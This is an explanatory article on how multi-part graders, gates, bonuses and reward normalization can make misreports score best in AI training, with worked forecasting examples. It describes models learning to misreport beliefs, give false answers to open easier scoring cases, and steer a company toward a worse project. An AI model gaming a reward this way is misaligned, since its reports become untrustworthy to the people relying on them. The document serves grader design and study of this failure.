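# How gated credit and all-or-nothing bonuses distort what AI models report

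## What is a multi-part grader, and when does a score reward an honest report?

A multi-part grader gives one score to an answer with several parts, called a compound answer. Developers of AI models often need such graders because they ask for a forecast and its details, an answer and a confidence in that answer, or a proof and the model's own verdict on the proof. The grader computes the score from the model's answer and the true outcome, and training makes the model more likely to give answers that score well. If the answer that scores best on average differs from what the model has reason to believe, training encourages the model to misreport.

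Suppose a model must predict, yes or no, whether regulators will approve a company's merger this year and whether the company's share price will end the year higher. It answers "no, yes". The merger is approved and the price rises, so the first answer is wrong and the second is right. A part-by-part grader gives one point for each right answer, so the model scores 1. A grader with gated credit counts the second point only if the first answer is right, so the model scores 0. A third grader gives one point for each right answer, plus an all-or-nothing bonus of one point if both are right. The model scores 1 under this grader too, but "yes, yes" would have scored 3.

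The model has to answer in January, and the answer with the best expected score depends on which of the three graders will be used, even though all three look like reasonable ways to mark an answer.

### Which answer pays

Call the events A ("the merger is approved") and B ("the share price ends the year higher"), and let the model hold these beliefs:

| | B: price higher | Not B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
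| A: merger approved | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Not A | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Total | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.00 |

The four inner numbers are joint probabilities, each for a combination of events. The totals are marginal probabilities, each for one event regardless of the other, so P(A) = 0.42 + 0.03 = 0.45 and P(B) = 0.42 + 0.27 = 0.69. A conditional probability is the chance of one event given another. It equals the joint probability divided by the marginal probability of the given event, so P(B given A) = 0.42 / 0.45 = 0.933. In the model's estimates, a higher price is almost certain with approval and about even without it, at 0.27 / 0.55 = 0.49.

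An answer's expected score is the sum of its scores under each possible outcome, each weighted by that outcome's probability. Under part-by-part grading, "no, yes" earns 1 point if both events happen, 0 if only A does, 2 if only B does and 1 if neither does, so its expected score is 0.42 + 0 + 0.54 + 0.28 = 1.24. The expected scores of the other answers are 1.14 for "yes, yes", 0.86 for "no, no" and 0.76 for "yes, no". The best report is the response with the highest expected score given the model's beliefs, which here is "no, yes". Because the points simply add, the model can also find the best report by choosing the more probable answer to each part separately, which is "no" to A (0.55) and "yes" to B (0.69).

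The combination in this answer, no merger and a higher price, has a probability of only 0.27, the third highest of the four. The most likely combination (the joint mode) is "yes, yes" at 0.42, while "no, yes" combines the most likely answer to each question taken alone (the marginal modes). Whether "no, yes" is honest depends on what the question asked for. It states exactly what the model believes if it answers two separate questions, but it would be wrong as an answer to "what is the most likely scenario?"

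A misreport is a best report that differs from the belief it is supposed to state, so identifying one requires first specifying that belief. If the two questions are separate, part-by-part grading produces no misreport. With the gate or the one-point bonus, "yes, yes" becomes the best report, so the model does best by predicting a merger it thinks will probably fail.

### Scoring a stated probability

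A bare "no" doesn't show whether a model puts the probability of "yes" at 0.45 or 0.01. A grader can score reported probabilities instead, but it needs a scoring method that doesn't encourage exaggeration.

Weather forecasters faced this problem long before AI developers did. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that verification schemes tempted forecasters into "playing the system" by forecasting something other than what they thought would happen. He proposed what is now called the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, so the score is negated when used as a reward.

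Let a model believe that an event has probability 0.7, and let it report some number p. Its expected reward is

−[0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p²] = −[0.21 + (p − 0.7)²].

The 0.21 is the penalty for not knowing the outcome, and no report can avoid it. The second term is the penalty for reporting anything other than 0.7, and it is zero only at p = 0.7. The same algebra works for any other belief q in place of 0.7.

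A score is a proper scoring rule if stating the true belief gives the highest expected value, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the first clear statement of the idea in its modern form to John McCarthy in 1956. The other classic example is the logarithmic score, which dates back at least to I. J. Good in 1952 and equals the logarithm of the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred. If the belief is 0.7 and the report is p, the expected reward is 0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p). Its slope, 0.7/p − 0.3/(1 − p), is zero exactly at p = 0.7.

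Plenty of natural-looking scores fail the test. One is the absolute error, the plain distance between the stated probability and the outcome. The table gives the expected reward for four reports when the belief is 0.7 (natural logarithms, and penalties with a minus sign):

| Report | Brier | Logarithmic | Absolute error | Right side of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.22 | −0.63 | −0.46 | 0.70 |
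| 0.7 | −0.21 | −0.61 | −0.42 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | −0.25 | −0.76 | −0.34 | 0.70 |
| 1.0 | −0.30 | minus infinity | −0.30 | 0.70 |

Under absolute error the best report is 1.0. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, show that the best report under this score is always 0 or 1, whichever is nearer the belief. The last column gives one point if the forecast falls on the right side of 0.5. Choe and Ramdas (2023), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, list this zero-one score as proper but not strictly proper. An honest report gets the best expected score, but so does claiming certainty in the likelier outcome, and yes-or-no grading has the same weakness.

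The Brier and logarithmic scores differ mainly in how heavily they penalize a confident mistake. The penalty for a forecast that is certain and wrong is 1 under the Brier score and infinite under the logarithmic score.

Some changes to a proper score are harmless. Waghmare and Ziegel note that one can multiply it by a positive constant, or add any amount that depends only on the outcome, without changing the best report. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, add that sums of proper scores stay proper. So if the merger grader asks for two probabilities and adds up two Brier scores, the best report is 0.45 and 0.69, the honest pair. (That pair still leaves out how the events hang together. The same two numbers are compatible with any probability from 0.14 to 0.45 that both happen.)

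Brehmer and Gneiting show that multiplying a proper score by a weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper. The best report is then proportional to weight times probability, so it tilts towards outcomes with larger weights. A gate is the extreme case, with a weight of one or zero.

### From grader to reward

So far we have treated the model as an ideal forecaster that works out its best report, the one with the highest expected score. A real language model learns to give that report, if it does, through reinforcement learning. The model is a policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. Training samples responses from the policy, grades them, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The grader's score is the reward, so repeating this over many prompts moves the model towards the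 policy with the highest expected reward, which is the policy that gives the best report.

*FutureWorld* (2026) is a typical training environment for forecasting agents. The agent searches for evidence, states a probability, and receives the negative Brier score once the event resolves. Output without a valid probability earns −1, the same score as a forecast that was certain and wrong.

On any single question, this reward can favour the wrong forecast. If the event happens, a report of 0.9 scores −0.01 and a report of 0.7 scores −0.09, so training reinforces 0.9 even where 0.7 was the right belief. If the event doesn't happen, 0.9 scores −0.81 and 0.7 scores −0.49. Over many questions where 0.7 is the right belief, 0.9 averages −0.25 and 0.7 averages −0.21, so the reward favours 0.7. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a forecast of 0.7 is calibrated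 only in aggregate, when about 30% of such events don't happen.

This training procedure doesn't check what the model believes. Suppose the grader gates the price question on the merger question, and training runs through thousands of cases like the one in the table. Some sampled responses say "no, yes" and others say "yes, yes". The second kind scores slightly higher on average, so it becomes more common. The model ends up predicting that mergers will go through when they will probably fail. It can learn to do this without any wish or plan to deceive, or even a representation of the grader.

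Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the most common way to reward reasoning models, gives 1 for an answer that passes an automatic check and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model believes "yes" with probability 0.7 and answers "yes" in a share p of its samples. Its expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1. Answering "yes" in 70% of samples, to match its belief, gives an expected reward of 0.58, while always answering "yes" gives 0.70. The model's answer probabilities therefore stop reflecting its uncertainty. A small change to the reward fixes this. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes an open-source system that samples an option and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct or 0 if it is not, minus the probability the model gave that option. On average, the resulting update is exactly half the step that would improve the Brier score directly.

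RLVR does not score the confidence a model states in words. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with RLVR on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several passages. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. When the researchers then asked the model to state its confidence in each answer, those confidences separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.37, which is what a model would show if it claimed near-certainty every time and was right 63% of the time. RLVR had narrowed this gap on HotpotQA, from 0.53 before training, but it widened the gap on unfamiliar datasets, from 0.40 to 0.46. The paper's method, RLCR, adds a Brier score on the stated confidence to the reward for correctness.

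Holding the task fixed and changing only the reward gives a cleaner test. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) did this with about 50,000 forecasting questions generated from news articles, each asking for a short answer and the probability that it is right. The answers were scored with a shifted Brier score, on which zero confidence always earns 0. When only accuracy was rewarded, the model's average score fell below 0, so it would have scored better by giving every answer zero confidence. Rewarding only the Brier score fixed the calibration, but the model then answered "Unknown" with near-zero confidence in about 40% of samples. This happened because a guess with a 5% chance of being right, honestly reported, has an expected reward of only 0.05², or 0.0025, compared with 0 for giving up. The honest guess still scores higher, but such a small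 difference provides a very weak training signal.

Where the reward is proper and the model gets a useful signal from it, reporting does improve. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained the open model GLM-4.5-Air as a forecasting agent with the negative Brier score. They also pinned down what "belief" should mean for such an agent: the best forecast that the evidence it has retrieved can support. To separate better searching from better reporting, they froze the articles and let the models before and after training forecast from the same ones. The trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 lower. (It was also 0.035 lower with no articles at all, so part of the gain has nothing to do with reading evidence.)

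The same work found that a proper grader is not enough if the training algorithm rescales the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the usual algorithm in these experiments, samples a group of responses to one question and subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, which is harmless. Standard GRPO then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which depends on how the event turned out. The score is therefore weighted differently for different outcomes, and this makes a proper score improper.

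A simple case shows the size of the tilt. Suppose a model's belief is 0.7 and a large group of its forecasts is bunched closely around 0.7. The spread of their Brier scores is proportional to 0.3 if the event happens and to 0.7 if it does not. Dividing each outcome's probability by its spread gives weights of 0.7/0.3 and 0.3/0.7, which are equivalent to a target of about 0.84. Once the forecasts have moved there, the same calculation gives about 0.92, and the target keeps moving towards certainty. Ye and colleagues point out that with more than two outcomes, the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes. In their runs it made forecasts too extreme. Both the Brier and the logarithmic scores got worse while accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

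*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that enough passes over the training data can also push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, even with outcome-based rewards such as the Brier score. A plausible reason is that the model remembers the results of events it has seen often enough, and 0% or 100% is the honest report for a remembered result. The paper suggests stopping training early. The fix for dividing by the standard deviation is simpler: leave that step out, as both Ye and colleagues and Chandak and colleagues do.

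## What should a model say when one part is scored only if a condition holds?

GRPO's division by the standard deviation distorts forecasts because it gives some outcomes more weight than others. Developers who use a gate weight outcomes unequally on purpose. They might score the share-price forecast only if regulators approve the merger, only if the model correctly predicted the regulators' decision, or only if the company acted on the forecast. If the model's answers can't affect the gate, its best report is the probability conditional on the gate being open. If they can, the model can often raise its expected score by choosing answers, even false ones, that make it more likely to be scored on a case that is easy to predict.

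### When the outcome opens the gate

In the merger example, the model puts approval (A) at 0.45, a higher share price (B) at 0.69, and a higher price given approval at 0.933. Suppose it reports a probability p for B, and the grader applies the negative Brier score only if regulators approve the merger. If they block it, the price forecast earns 0 whatever it was. The gate is open in two of the four possible outcomes, with probabilities 0.42 (price higher) and 0.03 (price not higher), so the expected reward is

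−[0.42 × (1 − p)² + 0.03 × p²] = −0.45 × [0.062 + (p − 0.933)²].

The best report is 0.933. Reporting 0.69, the model's belief about the price, roughly doubles the expected penalty, from 0.028 to 0.055.

The same thing happens with any weight that varies with the outcome. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) showed in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules* that the best report is then proportional to the weight times the true belief.

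The proof is short. Let q(y) be the probability that the model gives to outcome y, let S(p, y) be a proper score for the report p, and let w(y) be a weight that is never negative. The expected weighted score is the sum, over all outcomes, of q(y) × w(y) × S(p, y). Write W for the average weight, which is the sum of q(y) × w(y), and assume it isn't zero. Now define

r(y) = w(y) × q(y) / W.

These numbers are never negative and add up to 1, so r is a probability distribution. The expected weighted score equals W times the sum of r(y) × S(p, y), and that sum is the ordinary expected score of a forecaster who believes r and reports p. Because S is proper, that forecaster does best by reporting r. The model cannot change W, so r is also the model's best report, and it is the only best report if S is strictly proper.

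In the merger example, w is 1 for the two outcomes with approval and 0 for the other two, so r is the model's belief given approval. Less extreme weights also shift the best report toward the more heavily weighted outcomes, but by less. Suppose a developer cares most about disasters and multiplies the score by ten whenever one occurs. A model that assigns a 5% probability to a disaster then does best by reporting 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.95), or about 34%.

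Whether 0.933 is a misreport depends on the question. If the developer asked "If regulators approve the merger, how likely is the price to end the year higher?", 0.933 is what the model believes. The gate is also the right way to score that question, because the answer can't be tested if regulators block the merger. If the developer asked only how likely the price is to end the year higher, 0.933 overstates the model's belief by 24 percentage points. The simplest fix is often to reword the question and keep the grader as it is.

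The error can be large enough to reverse a yes-or-no answer. Suppose the grader counts the price answer only if regulators block the merger. The model's probability that the price will rise is above 0.5 overall but 0.49 if the merger is blocked, so answering "no" gives it the best expected score.

The choice of training questions can also create a gate. Suppose a developer writes questions in January about whether various events will happen by December, then in June trains a model on the questions that already have an answer. If an event happens in March, the answer to its question is known to be "yes" in March, but most "no" answers aren't known until December. The June training set therefore consists almost entirely of events that happened, and a model trained on it scores best by reporting probabilities close to 1.

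Here the gate depends on the event that the model is forecasting. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) studied this situation in public debate, where people mostly judge forecasts after something extreme has happened. Economists who had predicted the financial crisis of 2007–08, for example, gained a reputation for superior foresight. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official for failing to warn of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, though the Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. If only disasters lead to an evaluation, Lerch and colleagues write, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". The dilemma is that an honest forecaster looks bad on the cases that people choose to examine.

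Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 10,000 simulated observations. Each observation was the sum of a part that a good forecaster could know in advance and a larger part that was pure noise. The "perfect" forecaster knew the first part and reported it honestly. The "unconditional" forecaster knew only the long-run distribution. The "extremist" had the same knowledge as the perfect forecaster but always added 2.5, which is two and a half times the standard deviation of the observations. The table gives their average penalties (lower is better) on all observations and on the largest 5%:

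| Forecaster | Squared error, all | Squared error, largest 5% | Log penalty, all | Log penalty, largest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme cases. An observation usually ends up in the top 5% because of upward noise, which nobody could have predicted. For example, when the observation is 2, the perfect forecast averages 0.67 and the extremist's averages 3.17, which is slightly closer to the observation.

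In the simulations, the perfect forecaster won even on the extreme cases once the predictable part was large enough. Lerch and colleagues conclude that the dilemma arises when predictability is weak. That holds for the forecasters they compared, but the weighted-score theorem implies a broader problem. As long as any noise remains, the best report on the selected cases is the true belief with the part below the threshold removed, so some smaller exaggeration still scores better than an honest report.

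A developer who wants to emphasize extreme events has better tools, such as the threshold-weighted scores that *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) applies to flood and wind warnings. It's also safe to check existing forecasts by grouping them by what they predicted instead of by what happened, for example by measuring how often events with a 90% forecast occurred. But if the developer rewards only one group of forecasts, the model can gain by moving its forecast into or out of that group, so this grouping is safe only for checking.

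### When the model's own answer opens the gate

Consider again the grader that gives one point if the merger answer is right, and one point for a right price answer only if the merger answer was right as well. It suits a developer who sees no value in correct details attached to a wrong headline. The expected scores are:

| Answer (merger, price) | First point | Second point | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
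| yes, yes | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| no, no | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| no, yes | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| yes, no | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The winning answer, "yes, yes", scores 0.10 less than "no, no" on the first question but 0.14 more on the second, because the share price is much easier to predict if the merger goes through.

In general, if the first part is worth a points and the second part one point, a first answer x has the expected score

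P(x) × (a + m(x)),

where P(x) is the probability that x is right, and m(x) is the probability that the best follow-up answer is right given that x is. "Yes" comes to 0.45 × (1 + 0.933) and "no" to 0.55 × (1 + 0.509). An unlikely first answer can win if the details that go with it are predictable enough.

A developer can counter this by making the first part worth more. For each point the merger question is worth, "no" has an expected advantage of 0.10 points, while the price question gives "yes" an advantage of 0.14, so "no" scores better overall once the merger question is worth more than 1.4 points. The required amount grows in proportion to the number of details behind the gate. If the model had to answer five questions about the aftermath, each worth one point and as predictable as the share price, the merger question would need to be worth more than 7 points.

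Even then, only the merger answer matches what the model believes. With the merger question worth 2 points, the best report is "no, no", with an expected score of 1.38, but the model considers it only 31% likely that the price won't rise. The price answer counts only if regulators block the merger, and in that case the model thinks a rise is just under 50% likely. The second "no" is therefore an honest forecast of what follows a blocked merger, but it's a misreport as a separate answer about the price, however many points the merger question is worth.

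When a model states probabilities, the effect of adding a constant to the gated score depends on what opens the gate. If the outcome alone opens it, the constant doesn't change what the model should report, because the model gets the constant whenever regulators approve the merger, whatever it reported. If the model's own answer opens the gate, the model gets the constant only if that answer is right, so the constant works like extra points for the first part.

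Suppose the model answers "yes" or "no" on the merger for one point and states a probability for a higher price, which the grader scores only if the merger answer is right. The best probability is 0.933 after "yes" and 0.49 after "no". The expected totals depend on where the zero of the price score lies:

| Score for the price forecast | "Yes", then 0.933 | "No", then 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| Minus the Brier score | 0.42 | 0.41 |
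| 1 minus the Brier score | 0.87 | 0.96 |

The two price scores differ only by a constant, so without the gate they would have the same best report. With the gate, one score favours answering "yes" and the other favours "no".

A gated penalty can even reward a wrong first answer. Suppose the first part, worth 0.2 points, is to name the company's chief executive, which the model can do with certainty. The second part is to give the probability of a higher share price, and the negative Brier score applies only if the name is right. An honest forecast of 0.69 has an expected penalty of 0.69 × 0.31, or about 0.21, so answering both parts honestly earns slightly less than zero on average. A wrong name earns exactly zero because the penalty no longer applies, so the model does best by deliberately getting the name wrong.

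In this example, a larger reward for the name solves the problem. An honest forecast on a yes-or-no question has an expected Brier penalty of at most 0.25, so any reward above that is enough. The logarithmic score can require a larger reward when there are many possible outcomes. If a hundred outcomes are equally likely, the honest forecast has an expected penalty of 4.6, and a single point for the first part would not offset it.

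The same problem arises wherever the model must do something before the grader will score its forecast. A common case is writing the forecast in a format the grader can read. If an unreadable answer earned 0 and a readable one earned the negative Brier score, the best policy would be never to write a readable forecast. The forecasting environment FutureWorld avoids this by scoring unreadable answers −1, since no readable forecast can earn less.

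Even a large constant leaves some distortion. With the negative Brier score, the merger answer must be worth about 1.1 points before "no" becomes the best report. If the probability of approval were 0.495 instead of 0.45, with the same conditional probabilities for the share price, it would have to be worth about 9.5 points. The closer the two first answers are in probability, the more easily a difference in the details determines which one is the best report. But a misreport in such a close case is small, because the answer the model picks is nearly as likely as the other.

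### When the forecast decides what happens

A company can launch one of two projects. The model estimates that the first would succeed with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.1. It reports a probability for each, and the company launches the project with the higher reported probability. The grader then scores the forecast for that project as 1 minus its Brier score. The company never launches the other project, so the forecast for it can't be scored.

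If the model is honest, the company launches the first project, and the expected score is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If the model instead reports 0.05 for the first project and 0.1 for the second, the company launches the second, and the expected score is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. The model scores higher by understating the better project's chances, because the company then launches a project whose outcome is easier to predict, but the company's chance of success falls from 50% to 10%.

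A calibration check would not expose this, because the false forecasts all concern projects that nobody launched. Over many such decisions, the company would launch projects with a forecast of 10%, and about 10% of them would succeed. The same problem arises for an AI agent that rates several plans and carries out the highest-rated one, if the grader scores only that plan's rating.

Adding a constant to the score makes no difference if the company always launches exactly one project, because the model receives the constant whichever project is launched. It does matter if the company can decline both. Under the negative Brier score, the model would then do best by understating both projects' chances of success, so that the company launches neither and the model is guaranteed a score of 0.

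Economists met this problem in decision markets. In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed letting traders forecast the result of each option open to a decision maker, who would then choose one and cancel the trades on the others. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of how this goes wrong. A company must invest in solar or wind power, and the market puts the chance of a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The market rewards traders for improving on the previous forecast. The last trader agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is 1/3. If she corrects the solar figure, the company chooses wind, the market cancels the solar trades, and she earns nothing. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and she expects to earn 2/9 of a point.

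In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that if the forecasts fully determine the decision maker's choice, no score can make honesty about every option the expert's only best report. Suppose two experts agree about the option the company will choose but disagree about one it won't. The company will never observe the outcome they disagree about, so the same reports are best for both, and at least one of them can expect to score just as well or better by misreporting.

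Chen and colleagues show that choosing at random removes the obstacle. The decision maker must give every option some chance and divide the score by the probability of the option it took. Those probabilities then cancel out of the expected score, which becomes the sum of the ordinary expected scores for all the options, as if the company had tried every one. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. If every question has some chance of being graded, and the less likely ones count for proportionally more when picked, students have no reason to neglect some questions in favour of others.

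In the two-project example, suppose the company launches the project with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other project 10% of the time. If each score is divided by the project's chance of being launched, honest reports have an expected score of 0.75 + 0.91 = 1.66. Reporting 0.05 for the first project lowers the expected score to 1.46, because the company sometimes launches that project anyway. The division is necessary because without it, honest reports would have an expected score of 0.77, compared with 0.87 for the false report.

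This repair lowers the company's chance of success in the example from 50% to 46%, because the company must sometimes launch a project that it expects to fail. Chen and colleagues note that the probability of choosing the preferred option can be as close to 1 as the decision maker likes. But the score for a project with a 1% chance of being launched is multiplied by 100, so an expert's pay, or a model's reward, would depend heavily on rare events.

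The model in this example has no stake in either project and favors the second only because of the scoring. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* considers experts who do have a stake, such as a division head whose demand forecast determines whether her product gets funding. The decision doesn't affect the quantity she forecasts, so the company can score her forecast whatever it decides. She does best by reporting honestly if the company pays her a proper score minus whatever she gains from the decision, but the company must know that gain exactly. If it knows the gain only roughly, Boutilier derives bounds on how far she will misreport and how much the company can lose.

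### What the 2025 theorems rule out and allow

In the project example, a forecast affects the outcome only through the company's choice. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) covers the general case, in which a forecast may also affect the outcome in other ways.

Sometimes no correct forecast exists. Suppose policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above one half, and distancing always prevents the cases. Any forecast above one half leads to few cases and any other forecast leads to many, so every forecast is wrong. A conditional forecast avoids this problem by stating a separate probability for each possible response. "Many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the policymakers decide. Climate scientists similarly forecast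 temperatures under several emission scenarios.

The first theorem covers the case where we know only which things can influence which. A correct conditional forecast is then guaranteed to exist exactly when the conditions block every route from the forecast to the outcome. For example, a forecast that a share price will rise if regulators approve a merger may lead investors to buy. Their buying moves the price whatever the regulators do, so conditioning on the regulators' decision doesn't block that route.

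Even when a correct forecast exists, ordinary scores may not reward it. The second theorem concerns scores that depend only on the outcome and the forecast for the action taken, such as the Brier score in the project example. It shows that no nontrivial score of this kind is proper for every way forecasts might influence actions. The forecast that the grader scores can be false, as can forecasts about projects that nobody launches.

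A small change to the company's rule produces this result. The company now launches the second project only if its forecast is at least 0.3 and higher than the first project's. Otherwise, it launches the first. The true chances are still 0.5 and 0.1. An honest report leads the company to launch the first project, for an expected score of 0.75. If the model reports 0.2 for the first project and 0.3 for the second, the company launches the second. The false forecast of 0.3 lowers the expected score by (0.3 − 0.1)² = 0.04, but the expected score is still 0.91 − 0.04 = 0.87. The proof of the theorem likewise uses a hard case, an easy case, and a rule that leads to the easy case only after a false forecast. It also covers rules that give every action some chance, as long as the grader doesn't adjust the score for those chances.

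The theorem does not rule out scores that use more information. For example, the score can be divided by the probability of the action, but Boeken and colleagues point out that the grader must know that probability and that, otherwise, it's unclear whether an unbiased estimate of the weight exists. They also mention Rubi Hudson's proposal to have several forecasters compete in a zero-sum game. Their own positive results use two other approaches.

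The first is to score the model by how well things turn out. If the company always takes the action that looks best given the forecasts, and the model's score is the company's payoff, the model can't gain by understating the better project's chances. But it has no incentive to report exact probabilities either. Reports of 0.5 and 0.1 lead to the same launch as reports of 0.9 and 0.2, and both pairs score 0.5 on average. The score is therefore proper but not strictly proper.

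Adding a reward for accuracy can lead an expert to recommend a worse action. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, studied an expert who recommends one action and forecasts the result of that action only. Suppose the best action leads to one of ten equally likely outcomes, and another action is certain to lead to a bad outcome. Under a version of the Brier score with a maximum of 1, an honest forecast earns 0.1 for the first action and 1 for the second, so the expert recommends the bad action. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that a score which never rewards a bad recommendation can strictly reward honesty only about the expected payoff, and not about other features of the forecast such as the variance or the probability of a particular outcome.

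The remaining scores can be interpreted as the company offering the expert shares in the project at rising prices. The expert buys until the next share would cost more than it is worth, which reveals the expected payoff. In a simple version, the expert reports an expected payoff m, receives m shares, and pays m²/2 for them. If the true expected payoff is μ, the expert expects to earn m × μ − m²/2, which is highest at m = μ and then equals μ²/2. If success pays 1 and failure pays 0, this maximum is 0.125 for the first project and 0.005 for the second. The expert therefore does best by recommending the first project and valuing it at 0.5.

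Boeken and colleagues found that the company can still get an honest forecast of the whole distribution if it also knows a minimum gap between the expected payoffs of any two actions. The company pays the expert its own payoff plus a small multiple of a strictly proper score. If payoffs and scores both run from 0 to 1, and the multiple is smaller than the gap, the expert can't gain by recommending a worse action whose outcome is easier to predict.

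If the multiple is too large, the expert can gain by recommending a worse investment. Suppose a risky investment pays 1 or 0 with equal probability and a safe one pays 0.45 for certain, so the risky one's expected payoff is higher by 0.05. An honest forecast scores 0.75 for the risky investment and 1 for the safe one. With a multiple of 0.3, adding the multiplied score to the expected payoff gives 0.725 for the risky investment and 0.75 for the safe one, so the expert steers the company towards the safe one. With a multiple of 0.04, the totals are 0.53 and 0.49, so the expert favors the risky one. But the smaller multiple gives the expert very little reward for accuracy, and if two options might be almost equally good, even that multiple could lead the expert to favor the worse one.

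The other route is to remove the advantage of easy cases from the score. For an event with probability p and a forecast f, the expected Brier score is the forecast's error, (p − f)², plus an unavoidable penalty for uncertainty, p(1 − p). That penalty is 0.25 for the first project and 0.09 for the second, and this difference is the only reason to steer the company to the second. Boeken and colleagues prove that a grader can score the forecast by an unbiased estimate of the error alone. A forecast that matches the true probability then earns the same score on average, however uncertain the event.

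Estimating the error takes at least two outcomes for each action taken. If the company launches the project independently in n towns and it succeeds in a share s of them, the estimate is

(s − f)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

With a forecast of 0.5 and 12 successes in 20 towns, this is 0.010 − 0.013, or about −0.003. (An unbiased estimate of zero must sometimes be negative.) The method therefore suits forecasts that can be tested on many similar cases. It can't score a forecast about a single merger, which happens at most once.

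It also leaves the company with a problem, because an honest report about both projects isn't the only one with an expected error of zero. A report that gives a falsely low number for the first project and the true 10% for the second does equally well, since the company then launches the second and never tests the false number. The model no longer gains by steering the company to the worse project, but it doesn't lose anything either. To penalize the false number, the company would still have to launch the first project some of the time.

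## What should a model say when a bonus requires every part to be right?

Unlike a gate, an all-or-nothing bonus counts every answer, but it also makes the score depend on whether all of them are right together. In the merger example, a one-point bonus changes the report with the highest expected score from "no, yes" to "yes, yes", even though the model thinks approval is unlikely. A smaller bonus would be enough to cause the same change.

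Suppose the bonus is b points. The expected score of "no, yes" is then 1.24 + 0.27b, since 0.27 is the probability that both of its answers are right. The expected score of "yes, yes" is 1.14 + 0.42b. Switching to "yes, yes" costs 0.10 points on the separate questions and gains 0.15 points for every point of bonus, so it pays once the bonus exceeds two thirds of a point. ("No, no" and "yes, no" score less than "yes, yes" whatever the bonus.)

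### The likeliest parts and the likeliest whole

The general result comes from research on multi-label classification, where a program assigns several labels to one item, such as topics to a news article. *On label dependence and loss minimization in multi-label classification* (Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues, 2012) compares two common ways of counting errors. Hamming loss is the share of labels that are wrong, so minimizing it maximizes part-by-part credit. Subset 0/1 loss is 1 if any label is wrong and 0 otherwise, which corresponds to a grader that awards only the bonus.

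Let an answer have m parts, y₁ to yₘ, and let Y₁ to Yₘ be the truth. The expected number of right parts is

P(Y₁ = y₁) + P(Y₂ = y₂) + … + P(Yₘ = yₘ).

Each term depends on only one part of the answer, so the best report is the marginal modes. The expected all-or-nothing credit is a single joint probability,

P(Y₁ = y₁ and Y₂ = y₂ and … and Yₘ = yₘ),

which is highest for the joint mode. A grader that pays one point per part plus a bonus of b adds b times the second expression to the first. Raising the bonus can therefore only move the best report towards a likelier combination, at the cost of fewer right parts on average.

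Dembczyński and colleagues give two conditions under which the modes agree. The first is that the parts are independent. The probability of a combination is then the product of the probabilities of its parts, so choosing the most probable answer to each part maximizes it. The second is that the joint mode has a probability of at least 0.5. Each of its parts must then be at least that probable, so each is the more likely answer to its own question. When the modes agree, the same answer is best for both per-part credit and the bonus, so no bonus can change it. The merger example meets neither condition, because a price rise is almost twice as likely with approval as without it, and the joint mode has a probability of only 0.42.

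With two yes-or-no questions, the best report is always one of the two modes. With three, it can be something else. Take three deliveries, and let 1 stand for "on time" and 0 for "late". The model thinks a port strike may delay all three, and that otherwise one of them will probably be late. It gives 000 a probability of 0.25, each of 110, 101 and 011 a probability of 0.20, and 111 a probability of 0.15. Each delivery is then on time with probability 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.55. The table shows the expected scores with one point per part:

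| Answer | No bonus | Chance that all three are right | Bonus of 1 | Bonus of 3 | Bonus of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 1.65 | 0.15 | 1.80 | 2.10 | 2.40 |
| 110, 101 or 011 | 1.55 | 0.20 | 1.75 | 2.15 | 2.55 |
| 000 | 1.35 | 0.25 | 1.60 | 2.10 | 2.60 |

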